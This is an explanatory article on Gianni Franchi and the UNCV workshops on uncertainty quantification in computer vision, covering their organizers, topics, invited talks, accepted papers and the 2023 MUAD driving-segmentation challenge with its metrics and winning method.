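# Gianni Franchi and the UNCV workshops on uncertainty in computer vision

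## What the workshops are, who runs them and what they aim for

Models that analyse images do not reliably indicate when they are wrong. Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision (UNCV) is a series of academic workshops about this problem, held every year since 2022 alongside a large computer vision conference. The organizers work at universities, at the chipmaker NVIDIA and at valeo.ai, the AI laboratory of the French car-parts maker Valeo. Gianni Franchi, a researcher at the engineering school ENSTA Paris, joined the organizers for the second edition, in 2023.

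On the website of the first edition, UNCV (2022), the organizers credited deep learning with much of the previous decade's progress in computer vision but wrote that most current models "lack the ability to reason about the confidence of their predictions". They have repeated that sentence for every edition since. As a remedy, they propose uncertainty quantification, which covers any method for estimating how likely a model's predictions are to be wrong. Engineers can use these estimates to recognize failures and plan for them.

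### The problem, in one driving scene

Suppose a car's camera feeds a semantic segmentation model, which assigns a class such as road, pavement or pedestrian to every pixel of an image. The developers trained the model on a fixed list of ordinary street objects that doesn't include mattresses. A grey mattress is lying in the lane. The model can only choose among the classes it has, and it labels the mattress's pixels "road" with a confidence score of 97%, so the steering software keeps the car on course.

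The score is misleading because of how these models compute it. For each pixel, a typical network produces one raw number per class, then rescales these numbers so that they add up to 100%. A high score for "road" means only that the raw number for "road" was higher than those for the other classes, not that the pixels resemble the roads in the training images. *Make Me a BNN* (2024), which Franchi wrote with three other UNCV organizers and other colleagues, describes this failure, in which a standard network may make a wrong prediction with high confidence when an input is unlike its training data. The organizers' complaint is therefore slightly too strong if taken literally, because most models do produce a confidence score, even though nobody can safely act on it.

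Researchers call an input like the mattress out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data. *Torch-Uncertainty Overview* (Franchi, Lafage and colleagues, 2025), slides for a tutorial at the French AI conference PFIA, describes two ways in which new data can differ from the training data. P(x) is the distribution of images in training, and P′(x) is the distribution the car meets on the road. Fog changes how a street looks but not what is in it, so P(x) ≠ P′(x) while the classes stay the same. The mattress also changes the distribution of classes, so P(y) ≠ P′(y) too.

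The slides also divide uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. If rain blurs the edge between road and pavement, more training images won't help a network tell which side a given pixel falls on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. A network trained on images of a thousand mattresses would handle this one. Engineers can use the distinction to decide whether collecting more data is worth the money.

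Franchi and colleagues give two reasons why aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate. First, adding new measurements to the description of each case can reduce noise that was supposed to be irreducible. For example, an engineer who mounts a laser scanner beside the camera may recover an edge hidden by rain. Second, a shift such as fog can count as aleatoric, epistemic or both.

A confidence score also needs to be calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Of all the predictions a model makes at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. An ECE of zero is perfect, but even then the score may not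 help distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it gives every prediction 70% confidence.

A network that is well calibrated on familiar images can still be poor at detecting unfamiliar ones. *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning* (Franchi, 2024) compared several methods on image classification, including Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian neural network. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off. A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each internal weight instead of a single value. The two were about equally accurate, at 89.9% for dropout and 88.0% for the Bayesian network. Dropout was much better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.0% against 20.0%, but its error rate in telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones was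 81.6%, against 38.6% for the Bayesian network.

Combining ten independently trained networks removed much of both weaknesses. The ECE of the Bayesian method fell to 2.4%, and dropout's error rate on unfamiliar images fell to 26.4%. The combined prediction is a plain average:

P(y | x) ≈ (1/M) Σ P(y | x, ωₘ)

Here M is the number of networks and ωₘ stands for the weights of network m. Networks with different random starting points tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If some of them label the mattress "road" and others "car" or "wall", the average confidence in "road" drops, which gives the steering software a signal to slow down. But ten networks take roughly ten times the computing of one, which is hard to fit into a car. Much of Franchi's own research aims to reduce this computation.

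### Five editions and their aims

The UNCV workshops have taken place at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) and, in 2025, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR).

| Edition | Host conference | Date | Organizers in conference listings or calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNCV 2022 | ECCV, Tel Aviv | 23 October 2022 | 5 |
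| UNCV 2023 | ICCV, Paris | 3 October 2023 | 11 |
| UNCV 2024 | ECCV, Milan | 30 September 2024 | Only the contact, Andrea Pilzer |
| UNCV 2025 | CVPR, Nashville | 11 June 2025 | 9 |
| UNCV 2026 | ECCV, Malmö | 8 September 2026 | 9 |

The workshop's time slot has grown from a morning to a full day. ECCV's programme guide (2022) scheduled the first edition from 9:00 to 13:00. The 2025 edition had eight hours, according to CVPR's *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision*, and ECCV's *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision* (2026) scheduled the fifth edition from 9:00 to 17:30. The longer slot suggests a fuller programme, though not necessarily a larger audience.

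The organizers' aims have changed less than the schedule. In 2022 they wanted to make the vision community more aware of uncertainty in models, data and predictions. They also hoped to bring machine learning and vision specialists together to produce methods that "know when they do not know". The website listed two neglected research directions. One was developing new metrics that reflect what a vision system's uncertainty estimates are used for, such as the decisions that depend on them. The other was moving beyond a single best guess in tasks where an image has several valid interpretations.

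The organizers stated their aims more concretely in the ECCV programme guide. They wanted to extend uncertainty methods from classic research datasets to harder vision datasets and practical industrial uses. They also wanted a debate about how to fit uncertainty into a field that "often aims at 100% accuracy but does not always consider confidence". The aim about harder data is the easiest to check, by looking at the data used in the competitions and papers. Awareness is much harder to measure, and the organizers set no target for it.

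On the 2024 workshop website, UNCV (2024), the organizers still hoped to raise awareness, but they now also wanted discussion of how predictive uncertainty "can, and should, be effectively incorporated into models". The conference's page for the workshop, ECCV's *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision*, still has an older sentence about awareness in front of the new one, left as a comment in the typesetting code. The revision extends the discussion from the existence of uncertainty to design, namely which estimates to build in and what a system should do with them.

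A year later, the organizers added generative AI, meaning models that produce images or text, to their rationale. In the text for the fourth edition, UNCV (2025), they called the subject "more crucial than ever" at a time of generative AI but did not explain why, and they reused the paragraph word for word for the fifth edition, UNCV (2026). The call for papers by Pilzer (2026), *ECCV2026 workshop on uncertainty quantification*, comes closer to giving a reason because its topics include detecting hallucinations, which are plausible but invented content in a model's output. A model that hallucinates confidently has much the same problem as one that confidently labels the mattress "road".

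### The organizing committee

Andrea Pilzer of NVIDIA comes first in every published list of the workshops' organizers, and sent out the calls for the fourth and fifth editions. The ECCV (2024) table of workshops lists Pilzer as the contact for the third edition.

Pilzer, Yingzhen Li, Martin Trapp, Neill Campbell and Arno Solin organized the first edition. The following year, UNCV's call for papers, *"Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision" Workshop & Challenge at ICCV 2023* (2023), listed eleven organizers. Yingzhen Li had left, and seven people had joined: Franchi, his regular co-author Andrei Bursuc of valeo.ai, Elisa Ricci of the University of Trento, Rui Li of Aalto University in Finland, Angela Yao of the National University of Singapore, Wenlong Chen of Imperial College London and Ivor Simpson of the University of Sussex. The second edition was the first with a competition,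 which used a driving dataset that Franchi and colleagues had built.

By 2025 the committee was down to nine. Ricci, Rui Li, Chen, Simpson and Campbell were no longer listed, while Marcus Klasson, Tuan-Hung Vu of valeo.ai and Fatma Güney of Koç University in Turkey were new. In 2026 Ziyun Li of the Swedish technical university KTH replaced Klasson. Pilzer, Trapp and Solin are on all four published lists, and Franchi, Bursuc and Yao are on the three since 2023. The committee also has a tie to the car industry, since two of the nine organizers in 2026 worked at valeo.ai.

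ECCV's 2024 pages name only Pilzer as an organizer of the third edition. The laboratory's own announcement, *valeo.ai team at ECCV 2024* (2024), includes the workshop among the events its team was organizing, which suggests that Bursuc or Vu was involved, but it does not mention Franchi in that connection. Franchi may well have served that year, given the organizer lists for the editions before and after, but the conference's listings do not confirm it. Franchi did not organize every edition, because the 2022 list is complete and does not include Franchi.

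### Franchi's posts, research and role

Franchi came to uncertainty from image processing. Franchi's CV lists a 2016 doctorate from Mines ParisTech on machine learning for images that combine many measurements per pixel, followed by postdoctoral posts at Siegen in Germany and at Paris-Sud University. ENSTA Paris appointed Franchi assistant professor in 2020. According to a personal website, Franchi is now a professor at ENSTA Paris and research director at AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency, and heads its Trustworthy AI group. The group studies uncertainty, explainable AI, attacks on models and deepfake detection.

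Franchi and Bursuc worked together before either joined the committee. Their first joint paper in the CV is TRADI, from 2020. It tracks how a network's weights vary during ordinary training, then draws new sets of weights from that spread, so one training run yields many slightly different networks to average. Packed-Ensembles, from 2023, fits several small networks inside a large one and runs them together. According to Franchi's 2024 slides, its accuracy and uncertainty estimates are about as good as those of separately trained networks if the large network is big enough.

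*Make Me a BNN* starts from an already trained network. The method replaces the network's normalization layers, which keep its internal signals on a steady scale, with layers that multiply the signal's scale by (1 + ε), where ε is a new random number on each run. After a short retraining of those layers, repeated runs on the same image give different answers, and the spread of the answers indicates the uncertainty. All three methods provide the benefit of an ensemble with a fraction of the computing resources. Bursuc, Pilzer and Yao also worked on this paper, so by 2024 the committee was partly a research collaboration.

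The clearest record of Franchi's role in the workshops is for 2023. The CV lists Franchi as chair and program chair of the ICCV workshop, and as an organizer of the competition. Another entry dates the chair role to "2022–2023", which could mean Franchi also chaired the first edition, but the CV's list of meetings includes no workshop before ICCV 2023. All eleven organizers signed the competition report, which appeared in the conference proceedings, CVF's *Uncertainty Estimation for Computer Vision* (2023). Franchi's name comes last, usually the senior researcher's place.

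Franchi has also taught tutorials on the subject at several conferences, separate from UNCV. One took place at ECCV 2024, which also hosted the third UNCV workshop, so the two are easy to confuse. *A Bayesian Odyssey in Uncertainty* (Bursuc, 2024) lists the tutorial's presenters as Franchi, Bursuc, Adrien Lafage, Olivier Laurent, Alexander Immer and Pavel Izmailov. Earlier that year, WACV Daily, the newsletter of another vision conference, introduced Franchi as the teacher of a tutorial on an "emerging field" (*The nuts and bolts of Uncertainty Quantification*, 2024).

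In the slides for PFIA, Franchi gives two reasons for studying uncertainty in computer vision. A wrong prediction can do severe harm in medicine or autonomous driving, and the people who act on a prediction need to know how far to trust it. *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, an ECCV 2022 paper by Franchi, Yu, Bursuc and colleagues, had made a similar argument. It called uncertainty estimates essential for putting neural networks into real autonomous systems, and said that most of the successful methods need too much computing.

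The PFIA slides add some less dramatic uses. For example, a model's uncertainty can help engineers choose which images to pay people to annotate, because the model can often learn most from the images it is least certain about. Franchi also argues in the slides that measuring uncertainty helps prevent overconfident predictions that lead to biased or unfair decisions. This is the weakest part of the case, because a model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about one group of people and underconfident about another. An engineer would notice this only by checking each group separately.

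## Calls for papers, invited talks and accepted work

Researchers can submit two main kinds of work to UNCV. A regular paper presents new results in up to eight pages, plus references, and appears in the conference's workshop proceedings if reviewers accept it. An extended abstract has up to four pages and is not included in the proceedings. It can describe preliminary work or summarize a paper that another venue has accepted or is reviewing. UNCV published these rules in the 2023 call, and Pilzer kept them for 2026.

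Extended abstracts let people discuss recent work with specialists and still publish it elsewhere. They make the workshop's output harder to count, since some are short versions of papers from other venues. Reviewers apply the main conference's policy to regular papers, but judge abstracts on whether they suit the workshop.

For the 2025 edition, UNCV moved the submission deadline to 20 March and scheduled decisions for 1 April, leaving twelve days for review. The first edition allowed a month, according to UNCV's *Call for Papers* (2022). That call also offered a $10,000 award, funded by a grant from the Future Fund's regranting programme, for the best paper on detecting OOD images with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Entrants had to include at least one model that was trained only on ImageNet's 1,000-class version and had an accuracy below 82%, presumably to keep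 the award open to groups without very large models.

In 2024 the organizers added a third track, for papers that the main conference had already accepted. They announced it on the workshop's website and, in the submission instructions, told authors to send these papers in their original format. The track, which was gone by 2025, let authors present finished work to a second audience with almost no extra effort.

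### Topics

The organizers listed the same twelve topics in 2022, 2023 and 2024, including ensembles of deep networks and the connections between neural networks and Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that gives each prediction an error margin, which widens as inputs move away from the training data. Very wide networks with random weights behave like Gaussian processes, so researchers can use Gaussian processes to study uncertainty in neural networks.

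Pilzer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision Workshop & Challenge at CVPR 2025*, dropped ensembles, Gaussian processes and real-time inference from the list and added generative AI, vision-language models and open-vocabulary methods. Vision-language models process images and text together, and open-vocabulary methods recognize objects from written descriptions instead of a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary model could in principle label the mattress in the road correctly, but engineers would need to know how far to trust a label that nobody had tested.

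Pilzer's 2026 call has sixteen topics. Besides hallucination, it lists conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones, and abstention, where a model declines to answer. Another new topic is world models, which predict how a scene will develop. The call also lists Bayesian methods by name again. UNCV's website still showed the 2025 topics while submissions were open.

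Some of the new topics appeared in workshop papers before the call listed them. UNCV's *Accepted Full Papers* (2023), which also lists extended abstracts, includes an abstract by Alexander Timans and colleagues on conformal prediction for the boxes that detectors draw around objects. Three of the twelve papers presented on stage in 2025 had "conformal" in their titles, a year before the call mentioned it. The organizers seem to have updated the list of topics partly in response to the submissions they were already receiving.

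### Invited talks

Programmes naming the speakers exist for 2022, 2023 and 2025. The speakers for 2024 and 2026 remain unidentified. ECCV's pages for those editions, the third and fifth, list no speakers, and the workshop's 2026 website carried a notice promising speakers "soon".

| Edition | Invited talks | Minutes for invited talks | Minutes for authors' talks | Minutes for posters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
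| UNCV 2022 | 3 | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| UNCV 2023 | 5 | 150 | 60 | 150 |
| UNCV 2025 | 7 | 280 | 50 | 80 |

The longer day mainly benefited invited speakers. Authors had as little time on stage in 2025 as in 2022, and nine of them shared a twenty-minute session.

According to UNCV, the speakers at the first edition were Yarin Gal, Sharon Yixuan Li and Alex Kendall. Gal and Kendall had earlier worked together on separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in vision models. The programme gives no titles for the three talks.

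The 2023 UNCV programme lists titles for all five talks. Janis Postels spoke on estimating epistemic uncertainty efficiently, Dan Hendrycks on anomaly detection, and Zeynep Akata on adding uncertainty estimates to trained models and communicating them to people. Fatma Güney covered types of uncertainty in self-driving, including those that researchers ignore.

Eric Nalisnick spoke about early-exit networks, which have several output layers at increasing depth. A car that must brake at once can use the first answer, while one with more time can wait for a later one. Later answers are better on average, but on a particular image the network may get the first answer right and the second wrong. For uncertainty estimates to be usable at any moment, they therefore need to become more informative as computation continues, instead of fluctuating.

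Seven people spoke in 2025, according to UNCV's *Workshop Program* (2025). Aleksandr Petiushko discussed safety in autonomous driving, Bolei Zhou training agents with human feedback and adversarial environments, and Judy Hoffman teaching robots from videos of people. The other four spoke about generative or language models, including Li, who returned to discuss detecting hallucinations, and Jindong Gu, who described the risks that images bring into language models.

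Arash Vahdat's talk, "Rare Yet Real", was about the less common outputs of generative models. A model that has learned which street scenes are likely will mostly generate ordinary ones. A developer testing a self-driving car needs unlikely scenes, such as a mattress in the lane, and has to find a way to generate them without also generating impossible ones.

Michael Kirchhof spoke about uncertainty in generated images and text. The research behind the talk began with a simpler case, the subject of his thesis, *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024). A vision network turns an image into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. A probabilistic version assigns the image a region instead, small for a sharp photograph and large for a blurred one that could show either of two animals. One paper in the thesis presents a benchmark that tests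 whether such uncertainty estimates still work on images from outside the training data.

Generated text is harder to judge because two captions can differ in wording and both be right. For example, "a parked car" and "a hatchback by the kerb" may describe the same photograph. Variation between a model's answers therefore does not always indicate uncertainty, and a useful method must separate differences in wording from differences in meaning.

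Invited talks shifted to generative AI faster than submitted papers did. Of the twelve papers presented on stage in 2025, only HARMONY has vision-language models in its title. The organizers chose the speakers, so the talks are better evidence of where the committee wanted the subject to go than of what most participants were working on. The programmes list no single organizer as responsible for these choices, so there are no grounds for attributing them to Franchi.

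### Accepted papers

The first contributed talk of 2022 was about localization uncertainty in anchor-free object detection. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds. An anchor-free detector does this without predefined boxes, typically by choosing a point on the object and predicting the distance from that point to each side of the box. Ordinary confidence scores cover the label, such as "car", but not the position of the box. If a van hides the right half of a car, the label and the left edge of the box can be certain while the right edge is still uncertain.

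A common way to estimate this uncertainty is to have the network predict an error margin σ along with each distance μ. During training, engineers compare the prediction with the true distance d and minimize

(d − μ)² / 2σ² + log σ

The first term penalizes errors, but less when σ is large. The second term penalizes a large σ, so the network cannot avoid a penalty by predicting a large σ everywhere. It does best by predicting a large σ only where its errors tend to be large. A planner could then leave more room on the hidden side of the car.

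Unfamiliar inputs were the largest theme in 2023, when eight of the 27 accepted titles mentioned out-of-distribution or out-of-domain data. The organizers chose four papers for oral presentation, including one by Silvio Galesso, Max Argus and Thomas Brox on "dense nearest-neighbour" detection. "Dense" means that the method scores every part of an image separately. Nearest-neighbour methods run the training images through a network and store the list of numbers it computes for each small patch. They then compute the same kind of list for each patch of a new image and measure its distance to the closest stored ones. Patches of ordinary asphalt have close neighbours. If the network's features distinguish the mattress from asphalt, its patches are far from all the stored ones, so the method flags them as unfamiliar even when the segmentation model is 97% confident in "road".

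Aishwarya Venkataramanan and colleagues presented another distance-based approach at the same edition, using the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

z is the list of numbers for the new input, μ is the average list for a class, and Σ records how the numbers vary together within that class. The formula measures how unusual an input is relative to the class's normal spread. It needs only μ and Σ, whereas the nearest-neighbour method needs a large store of examples. But it works best if each class forms a single, roughly elliptical cloud, which is doubtful for a class as varied as "building".

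The 2023 papers also partly reflect the organizers' early aim of moving beyond classic research datasets. Their titles cover medical scans, satellite and aerial observation, wildlife cameras and laser-based motion tracking. One paper, by Emanuele Ledda and colleagues, examines attacks on the uncertainty estimate itself. If an attacker can make a model confident in a wrong answer, any safety system that relies on that confidence will fail.

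Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) reported on that year's competition in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, published in the ECCV workshop proceedings. The 2025 CVPR proceedings contain five UNCV papers, two of them about conformal prediction when conditions change.

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose an engineer accepts an error rate α of 10% and has 99 labelled images that the model did not see in training.

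1. For each image, the engineer computes 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct class. A high result means that the model gave the truth little credit.
2. The engineer sorts the 99 results and takes the one at position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10), which is the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new image, the set contains every class whose confidence is at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

If the model gives 55% to car, 30% to van, 10% to bus and 5% to tram, the set is car and van. The method guarantees that

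P(correct class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

This holds even if the model's confidence scores are badly calibrated, because the threshold comes from how the model performed. A poor model produces larger sets. The size of the set is also useful, since a car could slow down or hand over control when the set grows too large.

The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same conditions as the 99 labelled ones. The mattress does not meet this requirement, and the method would return a set containing only "road" at 97% confidence in "road". The guarantee is also an average. If 80% of images show daylight and 20% show night, sets that contain the correct label 95% of the time by day and 70% by night still reach 90% overall.

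Kowshik Thopalli, Vivek Narayanaswamy and Jayaraman Thiagarajan addressed these weaknesses in a 2025 paper on the "surprising utility" of partitioning data into groups. In the usual version of this idea, the engineer calculates a separate threshold for each group, such as day and night. Each group then gets its own 90% guarantee, which still holds if the car starts driving mostly at night. The guarantees don't cover fog if no group includes it. Smaller groups also have fewer labelled images, so their thresholds are less precise.

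*View-Dependent Uncertainty Estimation of 3D Gaussian Splatting* (Han and Dumery, 2025), one of the 2025 spotlights, deals with 3D reconstruction rather than classification. Gaussian splatting rebuilds a three-dimensional scene from many small, soft-edged blobs. A blob's colour can change with the viewing angle, as a reflection does, so its colour may be certain from one side and uncertain from another. Han and Dumery therefore give each blob an uncertainty that also varies with the angle, using spherical harmonics, which are functions that can represent smooth patterns over all directions. Such estimates could help with cutting an object out of a scene or filling in the parts that no camera saw.

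### Returning participants and other workshops

The number of UNCV papers in CVF's proceedings fell from 15 in 2023, including the competition report, to 5 in 2025. The host conference may explain part of the fall. CVPR's calendar forced an early deadline, and Pilzer sent the 2025 call to one machine learning mailing list only 16 days before the original deadline. The proceedings also leave out extended abstracts, which made up 13 of the 27 accepted submissions in 2023.

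A few people have taken part more than once. Narayanaswamy and Thiagarajan, two of the fifteen authors in the 2025 proceedings, also had papers in the 2023 proceedings. Li is the only one of the fourteen known invited speakers to have given two talks. Hoffman co-authored an extended abstract in 2023 and spoke in 2025. Güney's involvement grew most clearly, from speaker in 2023 to organizer by 2025.

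These cases show continuity among a few people, but not that UNCV brought them together. Akata and Kirchhof, who spoke at different editions, had already published together in 2022. Uncertainty research grew while the workshop was running, but the timing alone doesn't establish that the workshop caused the growth. Stronger evidence of the workshop's influence would be a method or collaboration that began at UNCV, or attendance figures showing that more people kept returning.

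UNSURE, a workshop series on uncertainty in medical imaging held at the MICCAI conference, further complicates the question of credit because it is older than UNCV. Sudre, Mehta and colleagues (2025) edited the proceedings of its sixth edition, held in 2024, as *Uncertainty for Safe Utilization of Machine Learning in Medical Imaging*. UNSURE's *Uncertainty for Safe Utilization of Machine Learning in Medical Imaging* (2022) lists thirteen papers for the workshop held five weeks before the first UNCV. The call for that workshop already included hallucinations, meaning false detail that software adds when it sharpens or converts a scan. UNCV first mentioned hallucination in its 2026 call.

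The more general Workshop on Uncertainty in Machine Learning began in 2015 and has been annual since 2023, according to Visit Tartu's *WUML 2026 Workshop in Tartu*. In April 2025, Li co-organized a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR on uncertainty in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. ICML's *Seong Joon Oh invited talk* (2026) is from another workshop, on uncertainty in AI agents. Oh co-wrote three of the four main papers in Kirchhof's thesis.

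Several people have taken part in both UNCV and UNSURE. Ben Glocker gave a keynote at UNSURE in 2022 and had a paper at UNCV in 2023. Marianne Rakic presented work on medical images at UNCV 2023 and then co-edited UNSURE's 2024 proceedings. ECCV scheduled Franchi's 2024 tutorial for the same morning as UNCV, so the two competed for attention.

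## The 2023 competition on the MUAD driving dataset

The 2023 competition is the part of UNCV closest to Franchi's own research. Entrants had to label every pixel of street scenes from MUAD (Multiple Uncertainties for Autonomous Driving) and give a confidence score for each label. *MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) had introduced the dataset a year earlier. Franchi is the paper's first author, and Xuanlong Yu of ENSTA Paris and Paris-Saclay University is credited with an equal contribution. Yu is the first author of the competition report, and Franchi is the last. The CodaLab page, *MUAD Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation Challenge @ICCV2023*, names Yu as the organizer, and Yu answered entrants' questions on its forum. Franchi's clearest contribution was therefore the dataset, while Yu seems to have run the competition day to day.

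### The dataset

MUAD consists of 10,413 computer-generated images: 3,420 for training, 492 for validation and 6,501 for testing. The rendering software simulates how light travels through a street to the camera's sensor, including the effect of individual raindrops. It also produces a correct label for every pixel, whereas labelling one real bad-weather photograph can take a person more than three hours.

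The training and validation images show only normal weather and leave out nine kinds of object: trains, motorcycles, bicycles, bears, cows, deer, moose, food stands and garbage bags. These appear in the test images as OOD objects that should receive low confidence. A third of the images in each test subset show night scenes.

| Test subset | Images | OOD objects | Fog, rain or snow |
|---|---|---|---|
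| Normal | 551 | No | None |
| Overhead sun | 102 | No | None |
| OOD | 1,668 | Yes | None |
| Low adversity | 605 | No | Medium |
| High adversity | 602 | No | Heavy |
| Low adversity with OOD | 1,552 | Yes | Medium |
| High adversity with OOD | 1,421 | Yes | Heavy |

Franchi and colleagues designed the subsets on the assumption that bad weather causes aleatoric uncertainty and unfamiliar objects cause epistemic uncertainty. Fog can count as a source of either, so the subsets separate failures caused by weather from failures caused by objects more reliably than they separate the two types of uncertainty. No standard scale existed for the weather levels, so the team set them by eye.

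The separation between training and test objects was not quite complete. In *Dataset*, on the competition forum, Shyam671 (2023) asked why some training images contained bicycle labels. Yu replied that fewer than 500 pixels in the training and validation data had such labels. A single MUAD image has about two million pixels, so these labels are unlikely to have affected the results.

### The task and the metrics

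The server accepted entries from May to 14 August 2023. Entrants could download the test images but not the correct labels. For each image they submitted a class map, with one label per pixel, and a confidence map, with one score per pixel. The two maps did not have to come from the same model.

The organizers used five metrics. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures the quality of the class map. For each class,

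IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to that class, FP the number it wrongly assigns to that class, and FN the number it misses. If a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the model labels 90 pixels "pedestrian", 80 of them correctly, the IoU is 80 / (80 + 10 + 20), or 73%. The mIoU is the average over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one like road.

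The expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of pixels in confidence bin b and N is the total. For example, suppose 1,000 pixels fall into two bins. The first has 600 pixels with an average confidence of 95%, and the model gets 90% of them right. The second has 400 pixels with an average confidence of 60%, and the model gets 45% of them right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

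The other three metrics measure how well low confidence picks out OOD pixels. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD pixel has lower confidence than a random familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving them all would not change it.

The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of familiar pixels that the system wrongly flags when the confidence threshold is set just high enough to flag 95% of OOD pixels. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarizes precision, the share of flagged pixels that are OOD, across all levels of recall.

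AUPR is the stricter measure when OOD pixels are rare. In an image of a million pixels, 10,000 of which show the mattress in the road, a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 9,500 mattress pixels and 49,500 ordinary ones. About five out of six flagged pixels are false positives, although the detector's AUROC would probably be excellent.

In the dataset paper, Franchi and colleagues tested DeepLab v3+, a common segmentation network, on all five metrics. Its AUROC was 0.86 in clear weather, 0.63 in medium fog, rain or snow, and 0.60 in heavy weather. Even without OOD objects, heavy weather cut its mIoU from 69% to 23% and raised its ECE from 1% to 46%, because its confidence fell much less than its accuracy.

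### Results and the choice of ranking

*The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (Yu, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 73 teams registered and submitted more than 700 results. It lists 19 public entries, but the 19 rows in its table include the organizers' own baseline, a DeepLab v3+ network. Of the other 18, one has the same scores as the baseline on every metric, and another matches an ensemble that the eighth-placed team tested while developing its entry. That leaves about 16 distinct public entries, a small share of the teams that registered.

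| Place | Username | AUROC | mIoU | FPR95 | AUPR | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zuoyi | 0.9516 | 0.4887 | 0.1722 | 0.6053 | Not valid |
| 2 | arui | 0.9515 | 0.5123 | 0.1499 | 0.6379 | 0.0726 |
| 3 | bee | 0.9149 | 0.5340 | 0.2230 | 0.6072 | 0.0698 |
| 5 | rac | 0.8510 | 0.6454 | 0.3983 | 0.4435 | 0.0603 |
| 9 | Shyam671 | 0.8341 | 0.3817 | 0.3091 | 0.3038 | 0.0531 |
| 17 | Baseline | 0.7337 | 0.3690 | 0.5253 | 0.1790 | 0.2880 |
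| 19 | Sp4n | 0.7091 | 0.5309 | 0.7499 | 0.1907 | 0.0970 |

The organizers ranked entries by AUROC alone, and the winner led by 0.0001. They published no margins of error, and such a small difference could easily reverse on another set of images. The runner-up had better AUPR, FPR95 and mIoU, as well as a valid ECE, so an engineer choosing a model for a car would have good reason to prefer it. The entry with the best mIoU came fifth, the one with the best ECE came ninth, and the one in last place had the third-best mIoU.

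Yu and colleagues said they used AUROC because solutions "might involve trade-offs across various metrics". That is a reason to settle on a rule, but not a reason to choose AUROC. One advantage of AUROC is that it works even when confidence scores are not probabilities, as with the winner and two other entries in the top seven. The disadvantage is that it ignores the class map, and the fourth-placed entry had an mIoU of 0.3837, barely above the baseline. The organizers of BRAVO, the later competition, used a combined score instead.

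The top entries were still much better than the baseline at detecting unfamiliar objects. To catch 95% of the pixels in those objects, the baseline would wrongly flag 53% of familiar pixels and the runner-up 15%. But 15% of a MUAD image is about 300,000 pixels, too many false alarms for a car to brake at each one.

### How the winning entry worked

The winning team, Yi Zuo and colleagues at Xidian University in China, built its entry in five steps.

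1. The team trained three large networks on Cityscapes, a dataset of real street photographs. Two used a design called Mask2Former, which proposes whole regions and gives each a class. The third, SegFormer, classifies pixels more directly.
2. It then trained the networks on MUAD images with simulated bad weather. To imitate rain, the team made random noise, rotated and blurred it into streaks, and laid it over the picture. To imitate night, it changed the brightness, contrast and colours.
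3. For the class map, the three networks voted on each pixel. SegFormer's answer decided ties.
4. For the confidence map, the team went back to the networks trained on Cityscapes and adjusted them to MUAD separately, with larger training steps. It merged the confidence scores a and b of the two Mask2Former networks as 1 / (1/a + 1/b). Wherever the result was below 0.6, it replaced SegFormer's score.
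5. Finally, the team smoothed the low-confidence areas and divided the map into connected regions. If more than half the pixels in a region had confidence below 0.4, every pixel in the region received the lowest score found there.

The last step suits objects such as the mattress, where a network may have low confidence at the edges and stripes but high confidence on a plain grey patch in the middle. Spreading the lowest score across the region fills this gap and improves the ranking of its pixels, but the scores then no longer estimate how often the labels are right. The team's raw scores were presumably not probabilities, because the merging formula can never give a result above 0.5 for two probabilities, and the cut-off of 0.6 would then have no effect. This would explain the missing ECE.

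The team treated classes and confidence separately because it noticed that mIoU gradually rose during training while AUROC fell. It attributed this to the networks fitting the known classes ever more closely without adapting to unknown ones. Training that rewards only the choice among known classes does not discourage confident predictions about an unknown object, such as a cow. The team did not publish the training curves, so the size of the effect is unknown.

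Lafage, Laurent and colleagues later found a related pattern on MUAD (*Torch-Uncertainty*, 2025). As one network trained, different metrics reached their best values at different times. Their software, which Franchi's group develops, can therefore save a separate copy of the network for each metric. But accuracy and OOD detection do not always conflict, since the top three entries in 2023 clearly beat the baseline on both.

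The winning networks had already trained on real examples of three of the nine excluded categories, because trains, motorcycles and bicycles are labelled classes in Cityscapes. This weakens the claim that the OOD objects were new to the model. The team did not test whether the earlier exposure helped.

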